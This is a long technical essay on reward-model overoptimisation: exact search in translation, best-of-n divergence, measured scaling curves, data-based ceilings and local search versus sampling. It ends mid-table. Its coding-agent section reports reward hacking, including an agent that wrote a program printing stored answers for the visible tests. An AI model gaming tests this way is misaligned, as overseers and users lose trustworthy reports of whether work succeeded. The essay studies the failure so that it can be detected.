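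Restarts can also agree because they all miss the same candidates. If they begin only from candidates 1 to 6, for example, they all end at candidate 4 and never reach candidate 10. Restarts also share the reward model's errors, because they all use the same model. Restarts from candidates 9 to 12 would all end at candidate 10, the worst in the row, so agreement is evidence about U but not about V.

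A held-out scorer, which is a second measure of quality that the search never optimises, can provide some evidence about V. It could be a reward model trained on different comparisons. The developer runs a short search and a long one, then scores both results with the original reward model and the held-out scorer. If both scores rise with the longer search, the short search was probably limiting the results. If U rises and the held-out score falls, the longer search is probably exploiting errors in the reward model.

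This check misses errors that the two scorers share. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the best of 1,000 draws had a score of 4.6 and a true value of 2.3. A held-out scorer with equally large but independent errors would score that draw at 2.3 on average. If it shared half of its error variance with the reward model, its average score would be about 3.4, and the overscoring would look only half as large as it is. Shared errors are likely when both scorers start from the same pretrained model or learn from the same labellers. If a developer uses the held-out scorer to choose between outputs, it becomes part of the search, and the developer needs a new held-out scorer for this check.

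New human labels on the highest-scoring outputs test the reward model where the search is using it. Suppose the returned output scores 3 points higher than an ordinary one, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 95% of the time. If people prefer it in only 60 of 100 new comparisons, the score difference should be about 0.4 points. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between 60% and 95%.

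Labelling some lower-scoring outputs also helps. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) presents a method for finding a good output efficiently when scoring an output takes far fewer resources than checking it. The method's expected resource use is within a constant factor of the minimum, provided that higher-scoring outputs are at least as likely to pass the check. Someone diagnosing a reward model can't assume this, because the labels are supposed to test it. In the row, this assumption fails between candidates 4 and 10.

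People can only label outputs that have been found. If every search returned the same output, labellers might call it mediocre, but they couldn't say whether the reward model would score a better one higher. New labellers may also repeat the original labellers' mistakes. If people tend to choose confident answers without checking the facts, the reward model will learn that preference, and new labels from similar people will appear to confirm it.

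### Finding the highest score with certainty

The clearest demonstration of the difference between the two failures comes from machine translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) found the highest-scoring translation of every sentence in a test set and compared it with beam search's output. The score was the probability the translation model assigned to the text, not a learned preference. The model was trained to predict human translations one token at a time, without comparisons between good and bad outputs.

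A translation's score is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, including the probability of a marker that ends the text. Each logarithm is negative, so adding a token always lowers the score. Stahlberg and Byrne used this fact to avoid checking every possible translation:

1. Run beam search and record the score γ of the complete translation it finds.
2. Extend one beginning at a time, token by token, trying the end marker first. Follow each beginning as far as possible before going back to try another.
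3. Abandon a beginning once its score falls below γ, because every continuation will score lower still.
4. Whenever a complete translation scores above γ, raise γ to that score. Stop when no beginnings are left to extend.

The test set had 2,169 sentences to translate from English into German. "Greedy" in the table means beam search with a width of 1, which keeps only the most probable token at each step.

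| Search | Missed the highest score | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the highest-scoring translation was the empty string. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower, but the search still missed the highest-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences. With a larger and better translation model, the empty string still scored highest for 25.8% of sentences, so the problem was not limited to one weak model.

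An empty translation can score higher than a full one. Suppose, for example, that each of 20 tokens in a translation has a probability of 0.6. The whole translation then has a probability of about 0.00004, which is lower than that of an empty translation with a probability of 0.0001. Beam search usually discards the empty translation at the first step, when the alternatives are single words with much higher probabilities. It then can't compare the empty translation with the less probable full sentences that begin with those words.

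Stahlberg and Byrne count a search error whenever beam search misses a higher-scoring output. In many of these cases, exact search returns the empty string, which is worse than beam search's translation. Under the two-way test, these are failures of the scoring function rather than of search, because the better output has the lower score.

To check whether the empty string was an isolated mistake, Stahlberg and Byrne required every translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. They tested this on only 73% of the test set because the restriction makes exact search slower. Many of the highest-scoring translations were still far too short, with a cluster at 0.3 to 0.5 times the length of the source. Banning the empty translation therefore did not solve the problem, because the model gave high scores to short translations in general.

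On a smaller part of the test set, exact search had to return translations of the same length as beam search's, and both methods scored 37.0 BLEU. With length matched, the remaining search errors made no measurable difference to quality.

This result differs greatly from the 2.5% of Niehues and colleagues. The models and texts were different, but the counting method probably matters more. A good system's list of 50 translations is unlikely to include an empty one, so comparing lists would miss this error.

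### Is the empty string a mistake by the model?

A model can estimate probabilities perfectly and still give its highest probability to a bad text. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, so each has a tiny probability. Suppose a small fraction of the training examples are instead bad texts, drawn at random from a set of ten. If that fraction is above about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, each bad text is more probable than any single good one. A perfect search for the most probable text would then always return a bad one, even though random sampling would almost never do so.

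Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the basic LLaMA model, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. The prompts with empty results tended to be open-ended questions, which have many possible good answers. This fits the explanation that the probability is split among the good answers, leaving each one less probable than an empty response.

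No one seems to have published exact search results for the much larger models of 2025 and 2026. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same general point that random draws from current systems almost never produce the most probable text, which tends to be flat and repetitive anyway.

Reward models don't have this particular problem, because their scores don't have to add up to 1, so a reward model can give every good abstract a high score. Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, gave translation models a similar property. They replaced the usual probabilities, which divide a total of 1 among the possible next tokens, with a separate yes-or-no estimate for each token, so several good continuations could all score close to 1.

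With the usual probabilities, exact search from German into English achieved 23.7 BLEU, compared with 39.6 for beam search. With the separate estimates, exact search achieved 39.1 and beam search 39.3, so finding the highest-scoring translation did almost no harm once the scoring had changed. The empty-translation result therefore shows how bad the output can be when a search succeeds in maximising a flawed score, but it isn't evidence that reward models prefer empty answers.

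### Repeating the analysis with learned scorers

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) separates the causes of failure in a search that uses a learned verifier. A language model wrote solutions to maths problems step by step. At each step it produced 64 partial solutions, and the verifier kept the 8 it rated most likely to reach the correct answer.

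When the search failed to solve a problem, Yu and colleagues tested each partial solution by letting the language model complete it several times, and called it workable if any attempt reached the right answer. If there were workable partial solutions at some step but the verifier kept none of them, they attributed the failure to selection. If the language model produced no workable ones, they attributed it to generation.

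Selection caused between 77% and 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the set of problems. In a separate test of the first step, producing up to 256 partial solutions made it more likely that at least one was workable, but the verifier became only slightly better at keeping a workable one, and sometimes became worse.

The exact split is uncertain because the completions can miss workable partial solutions. On the harder problems, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution 16 times, so one with a 5% chance of success per attempt would look unworkable 44% of the time. The verifiers were trained on the correctness of answers rather than on human preferences. The study is still closer to the reward-model setting than the translation experiments, because the score came from a separate network trained to judge quality.

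### When a search error hides a scoring error

A search that misses the highest-scoring output sometimes returns a better one. Germann and colleagues measured how often this happened with an older kind of translation system. They compared a fast method, steepest ascent from a word-for-word translation, with a slow method that always found the highest-scoring translation. A person judged whether each translation was perfect.

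The climb missed the highest-scoring translation for 18 of 101 six-word sentences. In 5 of these cases, the missed translation was perfect and the returned one was not, so a better search would have helped. In 2 cases, the returned translation was perfect and the missed one was not, which Germann and colleagues call a "fortuitous" search error. In the other 11, both translations were perfect or neither was. On eight-word sentences, the climb missed the highest-scoring translation 43 times. A better search would have helped in 4 of these cases, and 5 were fortuitous.

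Search errors hid a much larger scoring problem in Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment. The model gave the highest score to an empty translation for half the sentences, but beam search never returned one, so its output alone would not have revealed the problem. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such models need just the right amount of search error to work well, which they find highly unsatisfactory.

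This protection disappears when the search improves. The search that starts only from candidates 1 to 6 will pass any test of its outputs, but if a developer adds more varied starting points, it can reach candidate 10, even though the reward model hasn't changed. Good results from a weak search are therefore evidence only about that search combined with that reward model. A developer who expects to search harder later can run a stronger search in advance and have people label what it finds.

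Improving the search does not always expose an error. In Stahlberg and Byrne's table, moving from greedy search to a beam width of 10 reduced search errors and raised the BLEU score by one point. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) likewise reports that, across earlier studies, beam widths of about 3 to 5 usually beat greedy search, but quality falls beyond a certain width.

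Even a very strong search may leave errors hidden when a reward model scores text. Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search works because adding a token always lowers the score. But a reward model's score can rise by any amount as a text gets longer, so a low score for an unfinished answer doesn't rule out a high score for the finished one.

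## How does true quality change as the search budget grows?

More searching can first raise the true value of the result and then lower it, even though the reward model and its errors stay the same. The table below shows this for best-of-n on the row of twelve candidates. Each draw is equally likely to be any of the twelve, and the search breaks ties in score at random.

| Draws n | Average U | Average V | Chance of returning candidate 10 |
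|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 1.92 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.68 | 2.28 | 16% |
| 3 | 5.41 | 2.20 | 23% |
| 5 | 6.34 | 1.63 | 35% |
| 10 | 7.52 | −0.06 | 58% |

The average true value peaks at n = 2, but the average score rises with every extra draw, so someone who watched only U would see no reason to stop at two. A second draw helps because, apart from candidate 10, the reward model never scores a worse candidate above a better one. Each further draw also makes candidate 10 more likely to appear, and the search returns it whenever it appears. After 100 draws the average true value is almost exactly −4.

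### How far best-of-n moves from the start distribution

The number of draws means nothing for a search that changes a model's weights, so researchers often measure the amount of searching by the KL divergence D instead. For best-of-n, the standard expression is

D = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula for D, let u be the share of the start distribution that scores below a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. D is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so D = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

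D doesn't depend on the reward model, and it grows slowly with the number of draws, from 1.4 for 10 draws to 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no single response has a noticeable probability. If the most likely response has probability δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ with n draws. With 1,000 draws and δ equal to one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where a language model gives the same few answers repeatedly, Beirami and colleagues found the formula clearly too high at about 20 draws.

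In the row, the formula gives 1.40 for 10 draws, close to the true divergence of 1.37. For 100 draws it gives 3.62, but the true divergence is 2.48. By then the search almost always returns candidate 10, and D can never exceed ln 12, which is about 2.48. Plotting V against the formula would show the search moving further away after its output had stopped changing.

### The first measured curves

Nobody can list every response to a real prompt, so researchers have to measure how V changes. Gao and colleagues made the first detailed measurements in 2022, with GPT-3 models that are now several generations old. They used a gold reward model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them, and kept the rest for testing. The start distribution was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. They searched against each reward model separately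 with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Two simple curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gain in gold score = g√D − hD
- reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = g√D − h√D ln √D

Here g and h are positive constants that differ between the two methods and between reward models. Under the first curve, the gain peaks at √D = g/(2h) and falls to zero when D is four times its value at the peak. Under the second, the gain falls to zero when D is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues doubt that the second curve holds for very small D, where its slope grows without limit.

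With best-of-n, the gold score declines very slowly after its peak as the number of draws grows. With the invented values g = 1 and h = 0.2, it peaks after about 1,400 draws, with a gain of 1.25. The gain is still 1.16 after 60,000 draws and falls to zero only after about 200 billion.

Gao and colleagues chose their formula for the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new gold scores well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data they already had. They couldn't find an equally good formula for the reward models' own scores.

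Larger reward models led to higher gold scores, and g and h changed smoothly with size, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same g worked for every size, so only h had to change. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same D.

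The averages hide a lot of variation between prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Draws n | Best-scoring answer | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score falls and then recovers, so the search isn't simply getting worse. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle. The gold score is therefore an imperfect measure of V, and Gao and colleagues note that their design can't detect errors caused by labels that don't match what people want.

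### Equal divergence does not mean equal exploitation

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger D than best-of-n to improve the gold score, and also to start lowering it. D grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, whereas it grew roughly with the square of the number of updates in reinforcement learning.

Some of that movement may be unrelated to the score. For example, training could make a model prefer "large" to "big", which would raise D without changing U or V. A small, targeted change can also alter the outputs that matter while D stays low. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using D to compare how hard different methods have optimised. D is still useful within one method, because the gold score followed a regular curve as D increased.

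The two methods looked more alike at equal values of U. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, but eventually reached a higher gold score. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given D, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

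### Training against newer judges

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar experiment on creative writing with Qwen3 models. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and name the better one, rather than score each story separately. In each round of training, the story-writing model produced two stories for a prompt, a judge picked the winner, and the story-writing model was updated to make the winner more likely relative to the loser. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the gold model. The researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

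In some runs, the gold rating clearly rose and then fell. A 4-billion-parameter writer trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering peaked at a gold rating of 803 and had dropped to 501 by update 460. On the usual Elo scale, a 302-point gap means the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one. Judges that gave only a verdict produced steadier results. Over eight matched pairs of runs, the average drop from the peak to the end was 60 points with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges.

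Ordinary accuracy tests gave the opposite result, with the reasoning judges agreeing with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Razin and colleagues also found that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much training will help, though Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause of their own result. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the writer.

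Weakening the regularisation that holds the writer near its starting model raised the peak gold rating from 357 at the strongest setting to 1,122 at the weakest, so moving further from the starting model did not always do harm. Those runs may have ended before the gold rating began to fall.

It is unclear how much these results reflect the quality of the writing. In one of the apparently successful runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had a different judge, which was also a Qwen3 model, compare 80 pairs of outputs from the two kinds of training. It preferred the verdict-only output in 42 pairs, close to an even split.

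### What can M comparisons support?

The peak should depend on how much data the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues found that training on more comparisons raised the gold score, but that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. They found no simple rule for how g and h depend on M.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large pool of responses whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability a. Someone collects M comparisons without knowing the true values or which responses the next prompt will make relevant. The search then returns one relevant response, and its gain is the amount by which V exceeds the pool's average. They prove that on average

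gain in V ≤ s√(2 min(D, ln(1 + 2aM))).

The expression contains two ceilings, one for how far the search moves and one for how much data there is, and the lower one applies.

The ceiling from D holds even for a perfect reward model. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity f after the search is at most D plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) before the search. Let f be t times the returned response's value above the pool's average, where t is any positive number. Before the search, that value is normal with standard deviation s, so the logarithm is t²s²/2. Dividing everything by t gives

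gain in V ≤ D/t + ts²/2.

The right-hand side reaches its minimum, s√(2D), at t = √(2D)/s. As a check, choosing the best of 1,000 responses by V itself gains 3.24 standard deviations, below the ceiling of 3.44 for that D.

The data put a ceiling on what the search can gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. In this model, the labels carry no information about a response that nobody compared, so returning one gains nothing on average. The search can therefore gain at most the value of the best relevant response among those compared, and on average at most 2aM of the compared responses are relevant.

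Let Z be that best response's value above the pool's average, or zero if none is above average. Then exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the same exponential over all the relevant compared responses. Its average is therefore at most (1 + 2aM) × exp(t²s²/2). Because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, taking logarithms gives

average of Z ≤ ln(1 + 2aM)/t + ts²/2.

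This is the earlier expression with ln(1 + 2aM) in place of D, so the same choice of t gives a ceiling of s√(2 ln(1 + 2aM)). The argument does not depend on the quality of the labels, so the ceiling would hold even if the data revealed the exact value of every compared response.

If every response is relevant to every prompt, so that a = 1, the data ceiling is 3.77 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.16 for 300,000. This 500-fold increase in data raises the ceiling by a factor of only about 1.37, and doubling the data from there would add less than 3%. When a is smaller, the first comparisons matter more. With a = 0.01, the same 500-fold increase raises the ceiling by a factor of 1.84.

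Aouad and colleagues also show that a search can come close to these upper limits. Their method takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair, and picks the highest-ranked response from a random subset whose size depends on the permitted D. For large D and M, it gains at least about s√(2 min(D, ln(a√(2M)))), which is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The guaranteed gain has the same form when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the method may need more data.

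The theorem explains why gains level off, but not why V falls. The reward model in the second proof gives each response its expected true value given the comparisons, and maximising that score never lowers V on average. V falls only if the reward model is wrong in a more harmful way. The theorem implies that moving much further than ln(1 + 2aM) brings no benefit, so that distance is one starting point for choosing n.

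### Does the formula fit?

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, giving 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each reward model, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest average gold score across all values of n.

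They fitted four curves to these peaks, each with two adjustable constants. The table shows each curve's R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) for the 0.6-billion-parameter reward models.

| Peak gain grows with | R², labels without noise | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| ln M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

Growth in proportion to M or √M clearly fits badly, so the benefit of more data shrinks quickly. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is much weaker, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and each fit uses only ten trained models. If the curves agree at both ends of that range, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise.

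The statistical tests couldn't distinguish the two curves for the 0.6-billion-parameter models. With noise-free labels, they favoured √(ln M) for the larger reward models, with an R² of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion. The paper's headline range of 97% to 99% excludes the runs with noisy labels, in which about a third of the labels differed from the noise-free ones and R² was between 0.947 and 0.963.

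The results were similar when the researchers gave each of the 8,192 responses a weight that rises exponentially with its score, instead of keeping only the best. This approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They didn't train a language model against the reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rule holds in real training.

The experiment also increases the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt supplies 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covers 2 prompts and the largest covers 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts, and 300,000 comparisons about two prompts might have helped far less.

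### Are the true values independent and normal?

The paper's plots show that the gold scores are not quite normal. Aouad and colleagues picked four prompts without looking at their scores and plotted all 8,192 gold scores for each against a normal curve. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. Skewness, which is zero for a normal distribution, ranged from −0.75 to −0.22. The creative-writing prompt was furthest from normal, and the mismatches were most visible in the tails.

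This may not matter much for the ceiling, because the proof only requires the average of exp(f) to be no larger than it would be for a normal distribution, and a short upper tail helps keep that average down. It matters more for the claim that best-of-n behaves like choosing among normal random numbers, because a search with thousands of draws depends on the upper tail. Four prompts are also too few to show what is typical.

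The independence assumption is a bigger problem, as it was for Marklund and colleagues' theorem, and the plots don't test it. All the tested responses answered new prompts, so a reward model could choose well among them only by generalising from other responses. If the theorem's assumptions held literally, it would have gained nothing. Aouad and colleagues treat *a* as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, but they don't estimate it.

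The size of a affects which ceiling applies. With at most 8,192 draws, D is at most 8.0, which limits the gain to 4.0 standard deviations. If a were 1, the data ceiling would pass that level at about 1,500 comparisons, after which more data could not raise the limit. The data ceiling remains the lower one up to 300,000 comparisons only if a is below about 0.005. The measured curve therefore supports slow growth with M, but it doesn't confirm the proof's explanation for it.

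### Longer searches by coding agents

Recent evidence from much longer searches comes from software, where an agent can spend hours revising a program until it passes a set of tests. Like a learned preference score, a test suite is an imperfect stand-in for what the user wants. But people or programs write its checks explicitly, so its errors don't come from having too few comparisons to learn from.

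*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and a set of tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined these features in ways the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might need both in one query. *SpecBench* measured the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

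They ran three agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, with three search methods. The first, AIDE, keeps a tree of programs and usually extends the one with the best visible score. The other two repeatedly revise a single program. One always continues from the latest version, and the other keeps the best version so far.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps. The worst gaps often grew too. Keeping the best version so far flattened the curve but did not eliminate the gap.

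In one run on the C compiler task, AIDE found a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Codex then wrote a 2,900-line program that recognised the visible test inputs and printed stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose it for its higher visible score.

Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but an agent that made an honest attempt and didn't finish would produce the same result. The gap can also grow while the program improves. For example, if the visible pass rate rises from 50% to 100% and the hidden one from 40% to 60%, the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 40.

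A gap can also exist without any search against the visible tests. The researchers used a different test suite to test a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. This 14.5-point gap is smaller than the median of 55 points for AIDE's runs on the same task, which suggests that searching against the visible tests added to the gap, although the compilers also differed in how much human help and development they had.

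An earlier study in the same paper measured real improvement more directly. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and the researchers checked whether training a whole neural network also became faster. The share of tasks with a faster small program exceeded the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

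## Does local search exploit a reward model more than sampling does?

A search can reach a high score by sampling many candidates and keeping the best, or by climbing, which means taking one candidate and raising its score in small steps. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the paper on variants of Goodhart's law, asked whether the two methods produce equally good outputs. He proposed comparing candidates with nearly the same score U. If those found by climbing have a lower average true value V than those found by sampling, climbing exploits the reward model's errors more.

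Garrabrant compared two ways an AI system could design rockets. In the first, the system optimises designs for a written specification, and people look through them until they approve one. In the second, it also optimises for the approval that an accurate model of a person predicts. He suspected the second was more dangerous. Approval might be a good guide among designs not optimised for it, but local search might find ways to win approval without improving the rocket.

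In the row of twelve candidates, candidates 3 and 8 both score 4, but their true values are 4 and 3 respectively, so a random draw that scores 4 has an average true value of 3.5. A climb can't stop at candidate 3, because it has a higher-scoring neighbour, so a climb that ends at a score of 4 always ends at candidate 8, which has a true value of 3.

Best-of-n selects by score alone, so at any given score its outputs have the same average true value as single random draws. Drawing more samples can therefore lower the average true value only by making high scores more common, whereas local search can also lower the average true value at each score.

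### A test with small networks

Two people who had discussed the question with Garrabrant ran a small experiment:

1. They trained a network with three hidden layers of ten units on random values at 1,023 random points, and used it as V. Untrained networks were too smooth and too easy to copy.
2. They trained a second network of the same design to match V at 50 random points, and used it as U.
3. They drew a million random points, then moved each one uphill on U for 50 gradient steps.
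4. They sorted the points into narrow bands of U and compared the average V of climbed and unclimbed points in each band.

Over ten repetitions, the climbed points had a lower average V in most bands. When the experimenters trained U to match V's slopes at the sampled points instead of its values, the result reversed. They also confirmed that the best of 100 draws had the same average V as single draws in the same band.

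A short calculation suggests why the slopes matter. Write U = V + X, where X is the error. A small step of size η along U's gradient raises V by about η(|∇V|² + ∇V·∇X) and raises X by about η(|∇X|² + ∇V·∇X). If the two slopes are unrelated, the shared term averages out to zero, and the share of the rise in score that comes from true value is

average |∇V|² / (average |∇V|² + average |∇X|²).

For random draws with independent, normally distributed V and X, the share of the score that comes from true value is the variance of V divided by the variance of U. Suppose V and X both have a standard deviation of 1, but X fluctuates over distances ten times shorter, so its slopes are ten times steeper. True value then accounts for half of a random draw's score but only about 1% of what a short climb adds. If V were ten times steeper than X instead, true value would account for about 99% of the climb's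 gain, and climbing would beat sampling at equal scores.

Sampling is therefore vulnerable to large errors in U, while climbing is vulnerable to errors that change sharply between nearby outputs. Training U to match V at 50 points can leave U's slopes wrong between those points, while training it to match V's slopes corrects the slopes that the climb follows. Bradley–Terry training fits the differences between pairs of outputs, which give information about slopes only if the two outputs are close together. The experiment used tiny networks and no human comparisons, so it shows that either result is possible but not which to expect from a real reward model.

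### Spikes and basins

Other replies to Garrabrant made opposite predictions. In one reply's example, errors are shaped like narrow spikes with broad bases. Random samples would rarely land near the top of a spike, but local search starting anywhere on its base would climb to the top.

According to another reply, local search is probably safer than sampling. Many almost-working rockets resemble a working one, so working designs probably have broad basins of attraction. A design that wins approval by spelling out a message to the inspector is fragile, because small changes would garble the message. The reply compared local search to rain falling on the United States, which is far more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower.

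Both arguments assume that local search tends to end in large basins, but they differ on whether bad outputs have large basins. The answer could differ between a reward model for rocket designs, where most changes to a design that exploits the model would break the exploit, and one for essays, where a flattering tone survives most edits.

The reply about spikes also questioned comparing climbs with random draws at equal U, because this leaves out the climbs' main advantage, which is that they usually reach higher scores. If true value rises steadily in one direction and the error spikes are about equally high everywhere, the best of many climbs will probably end on a spike where true value is also high. This argument depends on errors being about the same size everywhere, but they are often larger where training data are scarce.

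Some evidence suggests that steep errors cause problems in practice. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image generator by following the gradient of HPS v2.1, a learned model of people's image preferences. The score rose, but other reward measures and the visible quality of the images got worse. All the measures improved when the gradients came from a flattened version of the same reward model, which was less sensitive to small changes in the image and in its own weights. This fits the spike account, though it doesn't show how large the spikes' basins were.

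### How exposed is each search to bad outputs?

Let A be a set of bad outputs and p the probability that one draw from the start distribution lands in A. Best-of-n can return a member of A only if at least one of its draws is in A, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(best-of-n returns a member of A) ≤ np.

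The bound holds even if the reward model scores the members of A highest. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, likewise notes that how likely best-of-n is to find a rare exploit in practice depends on the exploit's original probability and the number of draws.

For climbing, the relevant probability is b, the chance that a climb from a random start ends in A. If A contains a single local optimum, b is its basin mass. The same argument gives

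P(k climbs return a member of A) ≤ kb.

Local search can reach bad outputs far more often than sampling does. If one sample in a billion is bad, best-of-n with 1,000 draws returns a bad output at most once in a million searches. But if the basins leading to those outputs cover 1% of the start distribution, 100 climbs reach at least one bad output 63% of the time.

In the row, p is 1/12 for candidate 10 and b is 4/12. A climb scores four candidates on average, so the table compares k climbs with both k draws and 4k draws.

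| k | Average V, k climbs | Average V, k draws | Average V, 4k draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | 1.92 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2.28 | 0.59 |
| 3 | −1.05 | 2.20 | −0.64 |
| 5 | −2.68 | 1.63 | −2.28 |

With two or more attempts, climbing looks much worse than sampling if one climb is counted as one draw. Most of the difference disappears when both methods score the same number of candidates, because both need the same number of evaluations on average to find candidate 10.

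Climbing even does better when the two methods have equal average scores. One climb has an average score of 6.67 and an average true value of 2.17, while best-of-6 has averages of 6.66 and 1.29. Best-of-6 sometimes returns a middling candidate, so it has to return candidate 10 more often (41% of the time, against 33%) to reach the same average score. The answer to Garrabrant's question can therefore depend on whether we compare individual candidates with equal scores or whole searches with equal average scores.

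In general, climbing increases exposure per evaluation if b/p is larger than the number of evaluations in a climb. Large spaces easily meet this condition because a basin may contain billions of times as many candidates as its optimum.

The bound also means that a narrow basin is not enough to make a bad output safe. A steepest-ascent climb that starts at a local optimum stays there, so b is never smaller than p for a bad local optimum. If the basin is narrow, climbing can find such an optimum less often per evaluation than sampling does, but not less often per attempt. Climbing makes a bad output less likely per attempt only when the output has higher-scoring neighbours that lead to good ones, such as an answer with a mistake that one edit would fix.

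### Searching among translations

Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, searched for high-scoring English translations of 150 Czech sentences, using a search that could make changes the translation generator would almost never make. They mainly tried to expose flaws in a reference-free version of COMET, a neural network that scores a translation using only the original sentence and the translation. It is similar to a reward model, although it was trained on human quality ratings instead of comparisons. As a held-out scorer, they used UniTE, a metric from a different team that also uses a human translation.

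The simplest search, reranking, is a form of best-of-n. For each sentence, a translation system produced 20 translations by beam search and 20 by random sampling, and reranking kept the one with the highest COMET score.

The other search was a genetic algorithm. It started with 2,000 candidates, 50 copies of each of the 40 translations. In each of 300 rounds, it repeatedly compared three candidates and kept the best as a parent. It then swapped the endings of some pairs of parents and randomly replaced, added or deleted words. New words came from the 40 translations and a Czech–English dictionary in one version, and from a full English word list in another.

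Jon and Bojar also tried an objective that added together reference-free COMET, ordinary COMET and BLEU. The last two need a reference translation, so they used the system's own 40 translations as references.

| Search | Reference-free COMET | Held-out UniTE |
|---|---|---|
| System's own first choice | 0.244 | 0.300 |
| Reranking by reference-free COMET | 0.384 | 0.327 |
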